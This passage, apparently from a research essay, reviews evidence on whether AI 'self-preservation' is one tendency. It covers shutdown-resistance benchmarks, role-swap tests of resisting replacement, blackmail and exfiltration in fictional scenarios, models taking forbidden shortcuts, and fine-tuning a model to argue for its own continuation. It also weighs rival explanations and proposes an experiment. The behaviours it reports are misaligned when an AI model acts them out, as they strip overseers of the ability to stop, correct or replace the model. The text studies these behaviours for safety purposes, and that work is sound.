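In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability. They gave autonomous replication a separate rating of "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use, and all the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, which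 probably favoured striking positive results.

The recorded developer sessions partly fix the lack of realism. Two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for sessions with an inserted order to stop and 0.81 for transcripts of real use. But Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models stop when told to. A model that persuaded its operator never to give the order would score as fully compliant.

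### Whether one form predicts another

In Petrova and Burden's data on 24 models, self-preservation loaded only −0.113 on the general factor, so a model's other behavior predicts it poorly. The next question is whether different forms of self-preservation predict one another.

Refusal to stop is fairly consistent across similar tasks. The seven models in *ShutdownMod* rank similarly by non-compliance on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. With only seven models, the margin of error is wide, and both benchmarks involve coding and use the same six orders.

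Other ways of keeping things running may not follow the same pattern. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. Some shortcuts kept a machine or a training run from being switched off, while another took credits from a different team's budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a shortcut in 16.7% of runs, the second-highest rate, although it had ignored only about 1% of genuine orders to stop in *ShutdownMod*. A result from one model can't establish that the two tendencies are unrelated, but it does show that a model can obey nearly all orders to stop and still take such shortcuts.

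Migliarini and colleagues measured resistance to replacement. They gave 23 models the benchmark scores of an AI system in use and of a candidate to replace it, where the candidate was always better on average. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the candidate. The self-preservation rate over *N* scenarios is

SPR = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[keeps the old system when in its role, and replaces it when in the candidate's role]

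where **1** equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A model that applied one standard in both roles would score 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%, a fast version of Grok 4 scored 77.7%, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%.

A model's developer would have been a poor predictor of its score. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and GPT-5.2 61.3%. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% and its 70-billion-parameter model 28.5%. Two versions of Qwen3-30B with the same base model scored 76.6% without reasoning training and 33.2% with it.

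Some of the reversals may be advocacy, with the model arguing for whichever role it was given. The researchers therefore also asked each model to judge the same scores as a neutral outsider. The candidate's decisions mostly agreed with the outsider's, so the inconsistency came mainly from models resisting replacement when they played the system in use. But when the candidate was only slightly better, gpt-oss-20b tended to keep the old system even as a neutral outsider. Reversals were most common at these small margins, so some of that model's reversals reflect it overselling itself as the candidate. A low score on the self-preservation test can also be misleading. In a version with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with lower benchmark scores.

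Comparing developers across tests gives only weak evidence that self-preservation behaviors covary. Grok models resisted most in both Palisade's test and the role-swap test, and Claude models resisted little in either. But Claude Opus 4 was among the models that attempted blackmail, and each test used different model versions.

### Training a model to value its continuation

Changing one behaviour in a single model is a better test. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The 1,362 training replies gave losses such as unfinished work and accumulated context as reasons for continuation. The instructions for writing them also required the model to admit its conflict of interest and accept that people had the final say.

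The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation. Models trained on the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing showed the most self-preservation. In one scenario, a university help desk was moving accounts to a new system, and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model kept recommending that it stay available during the move. A judge scored this 8 out of 10, in the band for persistent, strategic resistance. The judge also noted that the model had neither refused nor deceived anyone.

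The training clearly carried over from single questions to longer conversations. But the researchers had trained the model to argue, and the conversations mostly tested whether it argued. The conversations didn't test whether it would also ignore an order to stop, resist retraining or copy itself, so the result is weak evidence that these behaviors form a single category.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. Li and colleagues had trained Qwen3-32B on answers that reflected a philosophy of impermanence, which should discourage self-interested misconduct. When de la Fuente and Conmy repeated this, the rate of murder in fictional scenarios fell from at least 40% to about 5%, and exfiltration, meaning unauthorised transfers out of a system, fell from at least 40% to below 1%. Later training on ordinary instructions brought the combined rate back to about 41%. These results fit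 a single kind with one cause, but they also fit two separate tendencies that the same philosophy discourages. But in the models that Li and colleagues released, an extra stage of training on documents reduced exfiltration from 20.0% to 0% while murder rose from 4.7% to 8.7%, though the rise in murder is barely distinguishable from chance.

Autonomy may be a better category than self-preservation. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on written principles for either a "virtuous" or a "subordinate" agent. Virtuous models increasingly favoured freedom from monitoring, standing their ground and gaining resources, in what they endorsed and in how they acted. Subordinate models did so least, but were the most willing to help users with harmful requests. If these attitudes move together, resistance to shutdown might be one sign of a wider tendency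 not to defer to people. That could explain why self-preservation is weakly related to general good conduct, because deference makes a model less likely to resist people but more likely to help them do harm. However, the principles for virtuous agents explicitly recommended autonomy, so the attitudes may have moved together because the training text grouped them.

### Three explanations

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would have reason to avoid shutdown, protect its goals from change and acquire resources. A chess program can't win if someone unplugs it. Nick Bostrom later generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals. Let *p* be the chance that a model's goal is achieved if the model keeps running, *q* the chance if someone shuts it down, and *c* the weight the model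 gives to complying. On this account, it resists when

*p* − *q* > *c*

Thorstad objects that the thesis covers only part of this. Staying on may help with most goals, so *p* is larger than *q*, but a model may also have goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that make *c* large. Without knowing all of a model's goals and their weights, nobody can deduce that it will resist shutdown.

If the instrumental account is right, self-preservation could be a functional kind, like wings, with different mechanisms in different models. Researchers could then use changes in *p*, *q* and *c* to predict when a model will resist.

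A second possibility is that the model is imitating human writing, which is full of people fighting for their lives and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. A model in the role of a threatened AI may write what such a character would do. The label "self-preservation" would then cover whatever behaviors the stories group together, and resistance in a thriller-like email scenario might have little to do with resistance during a coding job. Published accounts of such tests could also add to the stories that models learn from, creating a looping effect.

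The behaviour may also be over-eager task completion. Chin reports that Palisade suggested reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding rewards models for getting around obstacles. A model might treat a shutdown notice as another obstacle, like a missing file. In that case, ignoring a shutdown order would be the same kind of behaviour as overspending a budget to meet a deadline, and would have no special connection with resisting retraining.

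The instrumental and task-completion accounts overlap, because a model that stays on to finish its task is using its continued operation as a means to that end. Their predictions differ once the current task no longer matters. The table lists each account's predictions.

| What researchers change | Means to a goal | Imitation of stories | Over-eager task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: shutdown clearly outranks the task | Resistance falls only if the model gives weight to obeying | Depends on the character that the prompt suggests | Resistance disappears |
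| Goals: someone cancels the task | Resistance continues if the model has other goals | Resistance continues if the story still calls for it | Resistance disappears |
| Threatened party: another system, not the model | The model protects it only if it is useful for a goal | The model may protect it out of loyalty or sympathy | The model protects it only if the task depends on it |

Experiments that change the instructions mostly suggest that models resist shutdown to complete a task rather than to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's environment and traced its resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what it treated as the main job. The resistance vanished when the prompt gave shutdown priority. According to Thorstad's account of the same investigation, it also vanished in three models when the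 prompt said they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased any resistance based on survival. Chin, however, reports that Palisade found more resistance when models learned they would never run again. The results may differ because only Google DeepMind's message gave a reason for the shutdown, which may have made the order clearer.

Changes to goals have similar effects. Biyani and colleagues tried six orders, and in all three settings models resisted least when the order said the task had been cancelled. Models often wrote that the task came first or was nearly done. One treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, although the warning included an order to stop. None of the named categories of reasons concerned survival, but 52% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

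*Instrumental Choices* also found that models took shortcuts more often when they helped with the task. Shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure could not succeed. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped. Adding existential stakes to the prompt had almost no effect. These results support narrow means-end behaviour, in which a model does what helps with its current task. They aren't evidence of a lasting aim to survive, and only some of the tasks involved shutdown.

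The role-swap results need another explanation. The candidate always performed better on average (in the inequality, *q* was at least as large as *p*), so a model concerned only with getting the work done should usually have accepted it. Models that rejected the candidate may have been acting for their own continuation, or playing the part of an incumbent. In Qwen3-30B without reasoning training, calling the successor a fine-tuned version of the old model reduced the rate from 76.6% to 67.9%, and calling it a competitor raised it to 81.4%. This fits the instrumental account, since a related successor is more likely to share the model's goals, but it also fits role-playing, since people in stories treat heirs and rivals differently.

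Other evidence supports imitation, but none of it is decisive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83.3% of cases when the scenario was about survival and in 16.7% when it was a game. The paper takes this as a sign of genuine survival instincts, but a model imitating human characters would probably change in the same way. Chin reports that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail by Claude from 65% to 19%, but this doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the stories. Fortune (2026) reports that models have protected other models from shutdown, and that the researchers suggested imitation of human behaviour as one explanation.

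*Survive at All Costs* (2026) found misconduct in most of the models it tested on 1,000 scenarios, each combining a line of work, a role for the AI and a crisis. Because they all include a crisis, these scenarios can't show whether the crisis matters. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers who adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, and only then remove the threat, should expect less misconduct even if the threat had no effect, because they selected an unusually bad case and a changed version will tend to be closer to average.

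To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features independently across 11 scenarios and 23 models. Six features were strategic, such as whether the AI faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with people's, and six were non-strategic, such as irrelevant filler text. The two groups predicted misconduct about equally well. Stated goals, goal conflicts, warnings against misconduct and instructions about acting independently had larger effects than a threat to the AI. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, so the instrumental account may become more accurate in future.

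For the models tested so far, over-eager task completion best explains resistance to shutdown during a task. It doesn't explain resistance to replacement by a better system. These tests also don't rule out that models with goals of their own could have a lasting aim to survive, because Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt.

### The verdict and the missing experiment

On this evidence, researchers should split the label. Ignoring an order to stop during a task is one category, because a model's rate on one set of coding tasks somewhat predicts its rate on another. It may turn out to belong to a wider category of putting the task before instructions. Resisting replacement is a second category. Across six models, rates in the role-swap test correlated at 0.76 with rates in a version where the old system was a known security risk. Self-copying and resistance to retraining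 should stay separate until there is enough evidence to classify them. "Self-preservation" can still be a practical label for a list of tests, provided nobody takes a good result on one test as evidence of good results on the others.

We have good reason to be confident that one of these measures can't currently substitute for another. But we should have little confidence that they are separate kinds, because almost no one has measured several of them in the same models. There could be a strong correlation that no one has looked for.

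The missing experiment would do the following:

1. Test the same models for refusing to stop during a task, resisting replacement, resisting retraining, attempting to copy themselves in a sealed simulation, and arguing for their continuation.
2. Give each test a matched version in which the threat is to another system that is equally important to the task.
3. Include models from many developers, and predict each developer's results from the others'.
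4. Train one behaviour up or down in several of the models, and measure the rest again.

The matched versions are necessary because a model may interfere with any process that people have set up, whether or not its own operation is at stake. Let *s* be the rate at which it interferes when the threat is to itself, and *o* the rate when the threat is to the other system. Its specific tendency to preserve itself is then

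ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) − ln(*o* / (1 − *o*))

If the model interferes 10% of the time in both cases, the result is zero. If it interferes with its own shutdown 10% of the time and with the other system's 1% of the time, the result is about 2.4, which means the odds of interference are 11 times as high for its own shutdown.

The number of developers would limit the experiment, because by the confidence interval described earlier, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two measures would need about 16 independent cases to be distinguishable from zero. If the specific tendencies were strongly correlated across developers, and training against one reduced the others, researchers should keep the label. If the correlation disappeared after subtracting the matched versions, they should treat self-preservation as part of a general tendency to override people's decisions.
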